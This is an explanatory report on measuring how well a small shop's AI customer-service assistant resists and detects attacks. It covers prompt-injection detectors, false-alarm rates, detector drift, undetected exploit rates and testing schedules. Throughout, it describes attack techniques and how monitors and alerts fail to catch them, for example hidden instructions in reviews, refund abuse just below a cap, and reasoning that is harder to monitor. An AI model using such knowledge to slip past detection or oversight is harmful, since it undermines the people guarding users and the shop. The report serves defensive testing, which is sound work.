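To reduce the cost of model review, Heimann and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 check only what Haiku flagged. The pair caught 90% of the planted instructions, with no false alarms on ordinary contracts, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. Haiku alone wrongly flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless note to AI reviewers, but Opus cleared all of them. The models also caught some false claims of authority, which every trained classifier had missed. The researchers work for a company that sells contract review, and nobody has yet tried the arrangement on conversations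 like the shop's.

A reviewing model can fail without a visible error. Some models reason privately before they answer, and this reasoning counts towards the output token limit. If the limit is too low, the model returns nothing, and the software may record a default score. Leong set a limit of 16 tokens for three such models and got no valid scores in 100 attempts from any of them. One model, o3, needed 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes. A limit that works in a quick trial may therefore fail on real attacks. The shop should treat an empty response as a fault and send the session to another reviewer.

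### Unusual tool use and planted records

Some detectors monitor only the assistant's actions, not the conversation. In a normal session, the shop's assistant might look up one order and pay at most one refund. A session that looks up six orders should trigger an alert, whatever language the customer used. The shop can also count refunds per hour, per account and per product.

These counts miss an attack that looks like normal business, such as a single refund for a kettle that isn't broken. They also raise false alarms when business changes. If the manufacturer recalls a kettle, hundreds of honest customers may ask for refunds on the same day.

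Planted marker data produces far fewer false alarms. The red team already uses invented records with unique phone numbers, and the shop can keep a permanent set of them in its live database. No legitimate conversation should retrieve one, so almost any alert means that an attacker, a curious employee or a faulty program has improperly accessed the database. The alert should fire when a tool returns the record, not when the number appears in the assistant's reply, because an attacker could ask the assistant to disguise the number.

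Planted records are better at revealing bulk theft than the theft of a single record. If 50 of 100,000 customer records are false, an attacker who copies 1,000 at random has a 39% chance of copying a false one, compared with 0.05% for an attacker who copies only one record. The shop can also plant documents, such as an invented price list in the purchasing folder. If the search program gives the model that list during a customer's session, the folder's permissions have failed.

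### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the shop's assistant handles one million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. The share of alerts that are real is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Attacks are rare, so only about one alert in 12 is real. Real successes were also rare, which is why most of those reported by the shop's grader were false. At a 1% false alarm rate, the level at which Liu compares classifiers, there would be about 10,000 false alerts.

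Published precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, can therefore mislead. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 58.5% of attacks, with 88% precision and 98.3% accuracy. These figures imply that about 3.5% of the test prompts were attacks and that the filter flagged about 0.3% of the harmless prompts. In the shop's million sessions, the same filter would flag 58 or 59 attacks and nearly 3,000 harmless conversations, so its precision would be about 2%.

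People have to review the alerts, and at five minutes each, the 1,090 alerts in the first example take 91 hours. That is under two hours a week if the million sessions represent a year's traffic, but a day's work for 11 or 12 people if they represent one day's. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that human reviewers can't keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. People notice things that software misses. For example, a returns clerk may recognise a familiar fraud at once. But after dismissing 11 false alerts, a reviewer may dismiss the real one too.

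Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few attacks. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds only ten real alerts, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% removes 900 of the 1,000 false ones. Having a second model review the alerts can achieve much of this reduction. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff receive 81 real alerts and 50 false ones, but miss nine more attacks. This works only if the reviewing model isn't misled by the same things as the first detector.

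Staff can't easily find the missed attacks by reading sessions that raised no alert. In the first example, there are about 999,000 such sessions with ten attacks among them, so a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including an attack. The blue team needs known attacks to measure the detection rate, which is one reason to compare its alerts with the red team's records.

### How detectors go stale

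Attackers change their methods, so a detector that stays the same gradually gets worse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decline for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They trained a detector on one month of examples from 2023 and tested it on later ones. Over nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

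Retraining the detector every week largely solved the problem. The detector labelled each week's new messages itself, and the team added those labels to its training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut misses from 4% to 0.3% with no new human labels. The method depends on attacks changing gradually, because the detector can't correctly label attacks it doesn't recognise. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

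A change to the shop's system can suddenly weaken a detector. An output classifier trained on the old model's short replies may misjudge a new model's longer ones, and so may a grader. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so a model update can weaken monitors as well as refusals.

Detectors that read a model's internal numbers depend even more closely on its version. The probe in Anthropic's newer system reads numbers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a replacement model would probably need a new probe. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such an update by adding noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so monitoring confidence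 would have given little warning.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as about 2% of an embedding's length. But the random noise they define adds up to about 60% of that length across the embedding's roughly 900 numbers. Real updates may also move embeddings in more orderly ways. So the experiment is better evidence that confidence is a poor warning sign than that small updates ruin classifiers.

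Renaming a tool can disable an alert. If a rule counts calls to "refund" and developers rename the tool "issue_credit", the count falls to zero, which could be mistaken for a lack of attacks. Missing log fields can also make detection less reliable. Sheltron, one of the classifiers in Liu's test, uses a label that identifies where a text came from. It flagged 4.4% of harmless customer-service results with the right label and 85.6% with a generic one. A developer who removed that field from the logs could therefore cause many false alerts for the blue team.

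Replacing the detector is risky too. The first version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.6% of Heimann and colleagues' 683 harmless contracts, and the second version flagged 60.6%. The shop should run a new version alongside the old one on the same traffic before switching.

Thresholds go out of date when customers change. A threshold set in January may produce too many alerts in December, when more people write in a hurry, in other languages or about missing presents. Leong's monitor looks for such shifts by comparing recent scores with a stored sample from normal traffic:

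D = max |F_recent(x) − F_stored(x)|

where F(x) is the share of messages that score x or less. If 95% of the stored messages scored below 0.3 and only 75% of the latest 100 do, D is at least 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit found by running it on unchanged traffic.

The monitor detected 87% of the changes Leong created, after about 40 messages on average. Most of those changes replaced harmless messages with harmful ones, so the test shows that the monitor can detect shifts in scores, but not whether it can detect a drop in a classifier's accuracy. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong reset the limit using a representative sample.

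A detector that raises no alerts may be broken, so the shop can repeat its harmless-phrase check of the input filter every day, extend it to the other detectors, and confirm that each alert reaches a member of staff. It should also set an alarm for when a log field that is normally filled starts arriving empty. After a change to the model, prompt or tools, the shop needs fresh examples of both attacks and honest conversations from the new version, because recordings from the old one don't contain the new style of reply or the new tool names.

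## Scoring exploits and detections together

The blue team needs the red team's record of attacks to measure how many it misses. The two teams can score one exercise together to learn how easily an attacker could exploit the assistant and how often the shop would notice. AI research concentrates on the first question, and Srivastava and colleagues call attack success rate the standard metric across the literature.

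### Matching alerts to attempts

Each attempt gets an identifier, such as A-0417. In a private list, the red team records each attempt's identifier, the sessions, test accounts and reviews used, the technique, the time the first hostile text reached the system, and whether and when the forbidden outcome occurred. The blue team records the time of each alert, the session or account flagged, and how staff responded.

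After the exercise, someone who belongs to neither team should match the two records. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an attack test that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran at a critical infrastructure organisation. CISA's red team could not see all of the organisation's responses and had no "white team" of referees to help assess them.

The shop should agree on the matching rules beforehand. An alert might count if it identifies the right session, account or review, arrives before a deadline, and gives staff enough information to find the attack. An alert about a test customer's swearing would not count as detecting a fraudulent refund. If one alert about an unusual number of refunds covers 12 attempts, it should count for all 12 only if staff who followed it up would find them all.

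Some alerts won't match any attempt. Most are probably false alarms, but one could come from a real attacker active during the test. In a test at a US federal agency, CISA separated its own red team's activity from other events for this reason.

### The four possible results

Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and staff either get an alert in time or don't. A filter that blocks a message without alerting staff stops the attack, but the shop has not detected it.

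| | Alert in time | No alert in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeded** | Repair the control, and check that staff could have limited the loss | Repair both the control and the detection, and search old logs for real attacks of the same kind |
| **Attack failed** | Find out what stopped it, and keep it for future tests | Decide whether failures of this kind should raise an alert |

Successful attacks that nobody noticed are the most urgent, because criminals may already be using the same method. If staff noticed a successful attack, the shop still has a weakness to repair, since an alert doesn't return the money. A failed attack that raised an alert needs less work, but the shop should know whether the refund cap or the model's refusal stopped it, because the model may no longer refuse after the next update.

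It is tempting to ignore failed attacks that nobody noticed. However, an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting staff, who then close the attacker's account. On any attempt, the chance of a success is 0.03 and the chance of a failure that raises an alert is 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.097. A persistent attacker therefore gets a refund before the first such alert with probability

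0.03 / (0.03 + 0.097) ≈ 24%

If half of all failures raise an alert, the probability falls to about 6%. If none do, the attacker will eventually succeed. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker can't open another account.

In CISA's test at the critical infrastructure organisation, security software blocked the red team's first phishing attack and raised an alert, but the defenders neither read it nor responded. The red team then got in through a web server. If the defenders had read the alert, they would have known that an attacker was trying to get in.

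The shop can't investigate every failed attack, and many will be crude. It could set an alert for repeated failures from one account, or for any failure that got as far as a refund request. The red team should also confirm that a blocked attack ended. *Case Study*, published by the security company ProCheckUp, notes that after software blocked an attack's first step, the assessors had to check whether later steps had continued. In the shop, the input filter might block a customer's message after the assistant has already saved a hostile note from the previous message.

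### The undetected exploit rate

The undetected exploit rate is the share of attempts that succeed without an alert in time:

undetected exploit rate = attack success rate × share of successes missed

Suppose the red team makes 2,000 attempts on the mirrored copy before an update and 2,000 after, while the shop's usual detectors run on the copy's logs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 80 (4%) | 60 (3%) |
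| Successes with an alert in time | 72 | 24 |
| Successes missed | 8 (10% of successes) | 36 (60% of successes) |
| **Undetected exploit rate** | **0.4%** | **1.8%** |
| Failed attacks with an alert in time | 1,200 | 1,210 |
| All attacks with an alert in time | 1,272 (63.6%) | 1,234 (61.7%) |

Undetected exploits have more than quadrupled since the update, even though the assistant appears harder to exploit in the red team's tests and the blue team's overall detection rate has hardly changed. If fraudsters make 50 attempts a day, unnoticed fraudulent refunds would rise from about 6 a month to 27. One possible cause is an alert that counts order lookups. The old model might have triggered it by looking up several orders before paying a fraudulent refund, while the new one finds the right order at once.

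If the attempts are independent, chance could plausibly explain the fall from 80 successes to 60 (p is about 0.09), but it is very unlikely to explain the rise in missed successes from 8 to 36 (p is far below 0.001).

The formula uses the share of *successful* attacks that go undetected, which can differ greatly from the share of all attacks that go undetected. If the shop multiplied the success rate by the overall miss rate, it would get 4% × 36.4% ≈ 1.5% before the update and 3% × 38.3% ≈ 1.1% after it, and would wrongly conclude that the system had improved. It therefore has to match successes with detections for each attempt instead of using separate totals.

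### What AI tests have measured

There is little published evidence from AI systems that scores attacks and detections together. The closest case comes from a public contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe. Contestants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send a message without its user's permission. For each email, the organisers recorded whether a detector flagged it and whether the assistant made the right tool call. The assistant retrieved about 363,000 emails in the first phase, and the published counts, rounded, give all four results:

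| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call | 21,400 | 3,000 |
| No correct tool call | 161,600 | 177,000 |

About 6.7% of the emails produced the tool call the attacker wanted, and the detectors missed 12% of those, so the undetected exploit rate was 0.8%. Multiplying the 6.7% by the overall miss rate would have given 3.3%, about four times the actual rate. Flagged emails were about seven times as likely as unflagged ones to produce the call the attacker wanted. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal.

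The contest also shows that a defender may get many chances to catch an attacker before an attack succeeds. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier had failed 89 times on average, and those that beat a language model acting as a judge had failed 506 times. The contest didn't penalise failures, but a defender who monitored them could close an attacker's account long before the 89th.

The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to any live system because it combines several models and defences, and contestants chose which ones to attack. One of the five defences marks untrusted text instead of raising alerts, so some of the unflagged emails probably faced no detector.

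*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of assistants connected to business software, suggests that the rate could be much higher elsewhere. It reports attack success between 32% and 81% on eight models with no added filter. Three open-source filters each caught at most 1.5% of its attacks. If these rates applied to the same attacks, at least 79.5% of attempts on the most vulnerable model would succeed without a given filter flagging them. A filter that the team trained on the benchmark's own attacks cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points on three model families.

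*AgentShield* (2026), a system that sets traps for hijacked assistants, reports attack success and detection separately. It notes that an alarm can go off even when an attack doesn't fully succeed, so its detection rate isn't the same as the share of successful attacks it detects. It also ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each, without attacks, to measure false alarms. The shop needs to measure them too, because a detector that flagged every session would have an undetected exploit rate of zero.

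All three studies tested software detectors, so they provide no evidence about whether staff would act on an alert. That matters because in June 2026, OpenAI staff responded to an alert by letting the evaluation continue.

### Time to detect and time to harm

Time to detect is the time between the first hostile text reaching the system and an alert reaching a person. Time to harm starts at the same point and ends at the forbidden outcome. If the tool pays a refund after 40 seconds and the alert arrives after six minutes, the alert is too late to prevent that refund but may still prevent the next one. An attacker who gets £100 every two minutes will take about £1,000 in 20 minutes, so staff who close the account after six minutes would save most of that.

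The shop should therefore count alerts against two deadlines, the payment itself and the 15 minutes in its claim about watching for abuse. Suppose that, of the 60 successes after the update, 3 raised an alert before payment and a total of 24 did so within 15 minutes. The undetected exploit rate is then 1.8% by the 15-minute deadline and 2.85% by the stricter payment deadline.

An average time to detect would be misleading here. If the 24 alerts took five minutes on average, a report could give five minutes as the time to detect, even though staff received no alert within the deadline for the other 36 attacks. The share of successful attacks detected by each deadline counts the missed attacks in its denominator.

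In its 2024 advisory, CISA describes an alert that came too late. Its red team tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, but a proxy server probably blocked the transfer. The team then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte blocks. Hours later, the organisation blocked the domain the team was using and removed the team's access to the compromised machine. A score that ignored time would count this as a successful detection.

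Delaying the harm is sometimes easier than speeding up the alert. The refund tool could hold every payment above £50 for 30 minutes to give staff time to cancel it. This wouldn't help with a leaked address, because the attacker has it as soon as the reply appears, so a control that protects addresses has to act before the reply appears. An attack through a review gives the shop more time, since hours may pass after the review is posted before a question first retrieves it.

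### A grid of tested alerts

The undetected exploit rate combines many techniques into one figure. To see where detection fails, the shop can list the techniques from its test plan in a grid and record what happened when the red team tried each one. The grid needs separate columns for whether a rule exists, whether it fired an alert, and whether anyone acted on the alert, because each can happen without the next.

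| Technique | Does a rule exist? | Rule fired in latest test | A person acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection in the chat | Yes | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Instructions hidden in a review | Yes | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claiming another customer's order | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Repeated refunds just below the cap | Yes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 (alerts go to an unread mailbox) |
| A trick spread over many messages | No | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
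| Retrieving purchasing files | Yes | Not tested since a tool changed its name | Unknown |

Detection coverage is the share of listed techniques for which a recent test produced an alert that someone could act on. Techniques that the shop hasn't tested recently count as uncovered. The shop has rules for five of the six techniques, or 83%. If it requires at least eight alerts in ten tests, three rules pass, but one of those sends its alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads, so detection coverage is two in six, or 33%. If a single alert were enough, hidden instructions in a review would also count as covered.

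The last two columns need different tests. The red team can make thousands of attempts to test whether rules fire, but a small shop couldn't investigate 1,200 alerts in an afternoon. To measure how people respond, the red team needs to run a few attacks in production, spread over several weeks.

### Claimed and tested coverage in conventional security

Conventional security provides better evidence of the gap between having a rule and responding to an attack. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues) examined the rules of three commercial products that detect attacks on computers. The products had rules for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, which staff are less likely to prioritise, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. The study did not test the rules with attacks, so these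 percentages measure only whether rules existed.

Tests produce lower figures. Picus, a company that sells attack simulations, ran more than 338 million of them in its customers' systems in the first half of 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. The customers logged 58% of the simulated attacks but generated alerts for only 14%, as SecurityBrief US reports. The alert figure was also 14% in the previous year's report, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered, even though prevention has since risen from 62% to 69%. Picus has a commercial interest in finding gaps, and its customers may not be typical.

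Human defenders did little better in a test that CISA (2023) ran in 2022 at a large infrastructure organisation. The red team carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response, and CISA listed where the defenders should have detected each one. Ten drew no reported reaction. In the other three, the defenders isolated and examined a machine, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. The team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, so a test that scored only this first barrier would have rated the organisation very highly.

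In the 2024 advisory, the organisation had an alert for new administrator accounts, but someone had disabled it, and nobody noticed when the red team created an account. After the organisation switched the alert back on and the team created another account, the alert appeared on a monitoring screen. The second test showed that the alert could fire, but not whether anyone would have acted on it without knowing that an attack was coming.

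A purple-team exercise on an application is a closer parallel to the shop. Jardine (2020), writing for a security company, tested a file-sharing website and rated its logging, alerting and response for each type of attack as "yes", "no" or "partially". Most attacks left only partial traces in the logs, and none raised an alert. The site blocked attempts to guess usernames but could not detect them. Some misuse would not look like an error, such as an employee downloading 100 files in an hour with full permission.

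### How the scores can mislead

Because each row in a grid counts equally, a team can add ten easy rows for well-known hostile phrases, write a rule for each, and raise its coverage without getting any better at detecting hostile reviews. Even one row can hide large differences. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that products detected the same technique very differently from one evaluation to another, and concluded that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. CISA (2024) found that looking for "known-bad" signs made it harder for defenders at the federal agency to detect other methods. The shop should therefore test several versions of each technique, including some that the rule's writers haven't seen.

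Full coverage is also a poor target. The three products that Virkud and colleagues studied all lacked rules for the same 53 of the 191 techniques, often because detecting them would cause too many false alarms or because the attacker acts outside the organisation's computers.

Giving important techniques more weight helps, but someone has to choose the weights. A weighted score is

C = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

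where dᵢ is the share of tests of technique i in which a person acted, and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights, and the untested technique counted as zero, the shop's grid scores 32%. If a manager worried about fraud triples the weights for hostile reviews and repeated refunds, the score drops to 23%. If another manager cares most about privacy and gives claims on other customers' orders five times the normal weight, it rises to 55%. The shop should set its weights before the test and publish the grid alongside the score.

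*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied Sigma, a public collection of detection rules in which 84 of the 329 covered techniques depend on a single rule. If that rule stops working, its technique is no longer covered, though the grid may still show a rule for it. Changes to labels can also affect the score. In April 2026, Sigma's maintainers relabelled the collection to match a new edition of ATT&CK that renamed one tactic and created another. A grid organised by the old names would then show changes in coverage even though no rule had become better or worse. The shop can avoid this by keeping its own names for techniques.

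The undetected exploit rate, like the attack success rate, depends on which attacks the red team chooses. Rates from before and after an update are therefore comparable only if the mix of attacks stays the same.

Advance warning makes defenders look better. Rapid7, a security company, describes purple teaming as an open-book exercise in which the defenders know about the test from the start. In CISA's 2024 test, the defenders detected much of the red team's activity on the organisation's Linux computers only after CISA had officially notified them of the weakness the team had used to get in. They then cut off most of the red team's access over several weeks.

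A large test can also make defenders look better than they are, even if they had no warning. Two thousand attempts in a day would trigger almost any alert that counts messages, but a patient fraudster might make five a week. The shop could instead choose 30 attacks at random from those that succeeded on the mirrored copy and repeat them in production over a month without telling the blue team. If all 30 succeed and staff miss 18, the estimated miss rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. Multiplying that interval by the 3% success rate from the copy gives an undetected exploit rate between 1.3% and 2.3%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 3%.

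After the shop has recorded the secret result, it can hold an open replay to improve its detection. CISA did this at the federal agency, where the red team first imitated a real attacker and then worked with the defenders to examine how attacks had got past existing rules. The red team also proposed new rules based on an attacker's behaviour. The shop should keep its replay scores separate from the secret result, because the blue team knows what to look for by the time of the replay.

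## Deciding when to test

The 1.8% undetected exploit rate in the last section's example describes the assistant at the time of the test. Another prompt edit or another 300 manuals could change that rate within a week, so the shop needs rules for when to test again. It can test after every change, test at fixed intervals, or run a few attacks every day.

### What each schedule catches

Testing after every change finds a fault early and makes its cause easier to identify, because little else has changed since the last test. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests among the defences against harmful fine-tuning data and model updates. But the shop can only test after changes it knows about, so it would miss a silent update by the vendor. It also can't run a full test each time a customer posts a review. Testing only after changes would also miss new attack methods, which can make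 an unchanged assistant easier to exploit.

Testing at fixed intervals covers whatever is running that day, including any changes nobody noticed. If the red team adds new attacks each time, the test also shows whether the assistant is vulnerable to them. However, a fault that appears the day after a quarterly test can go unnoticed for three months. By then, a shop that edits its prompt every week has made about 13 edits, any of which could be the cause.

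A small sample that runs continuously can catch faults that come and go. Suppose the shop sends ten past attacks a day to the live assistant, one every 2.4 hours. A failure that lasted 16 hours, like Grok's in July 2025, would overlap with six or seven of them. If the failure made half of these attacks succeed, the shop would almost certainly see at least one success. If it made only 5% succeed, the chance would be between a quarter and a third. Small changes would take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% requires 590 attempts on each side of the comparison, and at ten a day, each set would take two months to collect.

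| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses or finds late |
|---|---|---|
| After every known change | Faults from prompt edits, retraining, new tools and announced model versions | Silent vendor updates, hostile reviews, new methods of attack |
| At fixed intervals | Any lasting fault that the attacks can reveal, whatever caused it | Brief faults between tests; lasting faults may go unnoticed until the next test |
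| A small sample all the time | Large failures, including some brief ones | Small rises in the success rate, and attacks outside the sample |

### How long the assistant runs untested

The value of a fixed interval depends on how often the system changes. Call the assistant "untested" if anything has changed since its last test. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance that none has arrived t days after a test is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T days between two tests gives the share of time in a tested state, and the rest is

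untested share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With one change every 30 days and a test every quarter, rT is about 3, and the assistant spends about 69% of its time untested. Weekly tests reduce this to 11%.

| Time between tests | One change every 30 days | One change a week |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 84% | 96% |
| Three months | 69% | 92% |
| One month | 37% | 77% |
| One week | 11% | 37% |
| One day | 2% | 7% |

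When tests are much more frequent than changes, the untested share is roughly rT/2, so halving the interval halves it. Halving the interval barely reduces the share when tests are much rarer than changes. For example, a company that changes its assistant every week and moves from half-yearly to quarterly tests lowers its untested share only from 96% to 92%. At the three-year interval that DORA sets for banks, even a system that changed once every 30 days would be untested 97% of the time.

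The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, and that a test takes no time, but real changes often follow a routine. If the shop tests on Mondays and the manager always edits the prompt on Tuesdays, the assistant is untested about 86% of the time (six days in seven), compared with 37% in the table. Testing on Tuesday evenings would almost eliminate the untested time. Changes may also come in clusters, for example before Christmas. Clustering lowers the average untested share but concentrates the untested time in the busiest weeks.

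The formula counts every change equally, although correcting a spelling mistake matters less than replacing the model. An untested assistant may be perfectly safe, and a tested one may still be vulnerable, because a test does not find every fault. If each test has an independent chance d of finding a particular fault, the fault lasts on average

T × (1/d − 1/2)

days before the shop finds it. A quarterly test that finds 90% of faults leaves each one in place for about 56 days on average. A weekly test that finds only 30% leaves it for about 20 days, so a weak test run often can do better than a thorough one run rarely. This holds only if a fault missed one week might be found the next. A fixed set that lacks the right attack will miss the fault every week.

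The shop can reduce the untested share fastest by testing planned changes before customers receive them. It can run the attacks on a mirrored copy that has the new prompt before putting the prompt into service. Then r includes only the changes the shop doesn't control. Vendor updates may be a small part of these. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, quarterly tests would leave the model untested about 10% of the time. Documents change much more often because customers post reviews every day.

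### A plan for the shop

More frequent tests cost more, but they shorten the time that a fault can do damage. If a test costs c, harmful faults arrive at a rate of h a day, and each one loses the shop L a day until a test finds it, the average daily cost is

c/T + hLT/2

The first part is the cost of testing. The second is the loss from faults, each of which lasts T/2 days on average if the next test always finds it. The total is lowest when

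T = √(2c / (hL))

In the last section's example, an update raised the number of unnoticed fraudulent refunds from 6 to 27 a month. At £100 each, that is an extra loss of £2,100 a month, or £70 a day. Running the frozen set of 200 attacks once costs £16. If the shop expects two faults like this a year, the best interval between runs is about nine days. A fresh search costs £480, so if one fault a year is the kind only a search would find, the best interval between searches is about ten weeks.

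These inputs are guesses, but the square root makes the best interval less sensitive to them. If the loss were four times as large, the interval would only halve. Staff time can matter more than the price of messages. If checking each run of the frozen set takes £100 of staff time, the best interval grows from 9 days to 25. A grader that reads the refund tool's records reduces this checking, which makes frequent testing much more affordable.

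The calculation works for refunds because their cost can be measured in money. It works less well for a leaked address, which the shop can't take back. The daily sample should therefore include attacks on claims with a tolerated rate of zero, such as the claim about other customers' data, since a single successful attack is enough reason to act.

A plan based on these figures might look like this:

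| When | What the shop runs | Cost per run | Runs per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 10 attacks on the live assistant, spread over 24 hours | £0.80 | 365 | £292 |
| Every week | The frozen set of 200 attacks, on the live assistant | £16 | 52 | £832 |
| Before each weekly batch of prompt and filter edits | The same 200 attacks, on a mirrored copy with the edits | £16 | 52 | £832 |
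| Before a new model version, tool, permission or search method | 500 attacks on the old and new versions, then a fresh search | £560 | 4 | £2,240 |
| Every quarter | A fresh search that includes newly published methods, with people taking the hard cases | £480 | 4 | £1,920 |
| Twice a year | 30 attacks over a month, without telling the blue team | £2.40 | 2 | £5 |

The total is about £6,100 a year, plus the cost of the attacking model and staff time. The fault in the example would cost roughly £6,100 in three months. When a major change falls close to a quarterly search, one search can cover both.

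Under the plan, changes that affect what the assistant can spend or whose data it can read get the largest tests. All prompt edits get the same test, however minor they look, because a few lines about tone were enough to cause Grok's failure in July 2025. A large delivery of documents, such as the supplier's 300 manuals, should get the same test as a batch of prompt edits. If the shop's monitoring suggests that the vendor has changed the model, the shop can do the next weekly run early.

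The £100 cap needs testing only when developers change the refund tool or the software around it, and a handful of direct requests to the tool is enough.

### Published advice on intervals

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months. It also recommends extra tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. The interval should depend on how risky the agent is and how often it changes. Each test should repeat the attacks used at launch and add any developed since the previous test.

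Microsoft calls these intervals a reasonable starting point but gives no measurements to support them. If the operator skipped the extra tests after changes, the intervals would leave a system that changes every 30 days untested 69% and 84% of the time. Most of the protection therefore comes from those extra tests, which depend on somebody noticing the change and judging it significant. Microsoft also recommends its own product for scheduling the scans, so it has a commercial interest in regular testing. Its guidance assumes that tests run in controlled environments that don't affect users, so an operator who follows it still needs some tests in production.

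No official standard has settled when to test. In their March 2026 review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, Rao and colleagues list the timing of monitoring as an open question. Participants in their workshops asked what the right interval was, whether "continuous" really meant continuous, and whether dates or events should trigger monitoring. Rao and colleagues also quote questions from earlier research about what should trigger a new evaluation, and whether evaluation can stop once a more powerful model is in use. They do not answer these questions, so an operator who has to justify an interval will need evidence from its own system, such as how often it changes and how many faults each test has found.

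### Vassilev's proof and its limits

Even if the assistant never changed, it would still need tests at fixed intervals, because attackers keep looking for new methods. Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean policies, filters and other checks that decide whether a prompt is acceptable.

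The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest. But putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it, and telling the model to ignore that sentence, would produce a longer prompt that is still forbidden.

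He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A program could then search through every prompt and every possible proof until it found such a proof, then output the prompt it was about. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes just 20 binary digits to write even if n is a million. For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n but output a prompt that only programs longer than n can output, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can't prove. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept a limited amount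 of text.

Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy. This step seems weaker than the rest of the argument, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could produce it. For example, a filter that blocked every message would let no forbidden prompt through, though it would be useless. The conclusion is still plausible for useful filters, mainly because, as Vassilev also argues, ordinary language is ambiguous and attackers can hide the same intent in endlessly many wordings.

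On 9 June 2026, after a peer-reviewed journal had published the proof, NIST publicised it as support for moving away from a "one and done" approach to security. NIST says Vassilev's alternative is to red team constantly, update guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

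That advice may be sound, but the proof doesn't help in choosing a schedule. It shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long that would take. The theorem would apply equally to a filter that attackers could beat in ten minutes, which would need constant attention, and one that would hold for a century, which might need a test once a year. The proof also doesn't depend on anything in the system changing, so it can't show whether a particular prompt edit or model update has made the system more vulnerable.

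Measurements such as the number of queries Nasr and colleagues' search needed to beat each defence, or the rate at which Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector got worse, are a better guide to when to test. The shop can likewise record how many attempts each quarterly search needs before its first success. If that number falls from 100 to 20, the shop has a reason to search more often. Code enforces the £100 cap, so the cap is unlikely to weaken in the same way.

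### What the law requires after a change

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Before selling one or putting it into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed.

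Whether a change counts can therefore depend on its effects. The requirements cover vulnerability to attack, among other risks, so an unplanned model update could count if it made a high-risk system much easier to exploit. A provider that doesn't test after an update may not know that it needs a new assessment.

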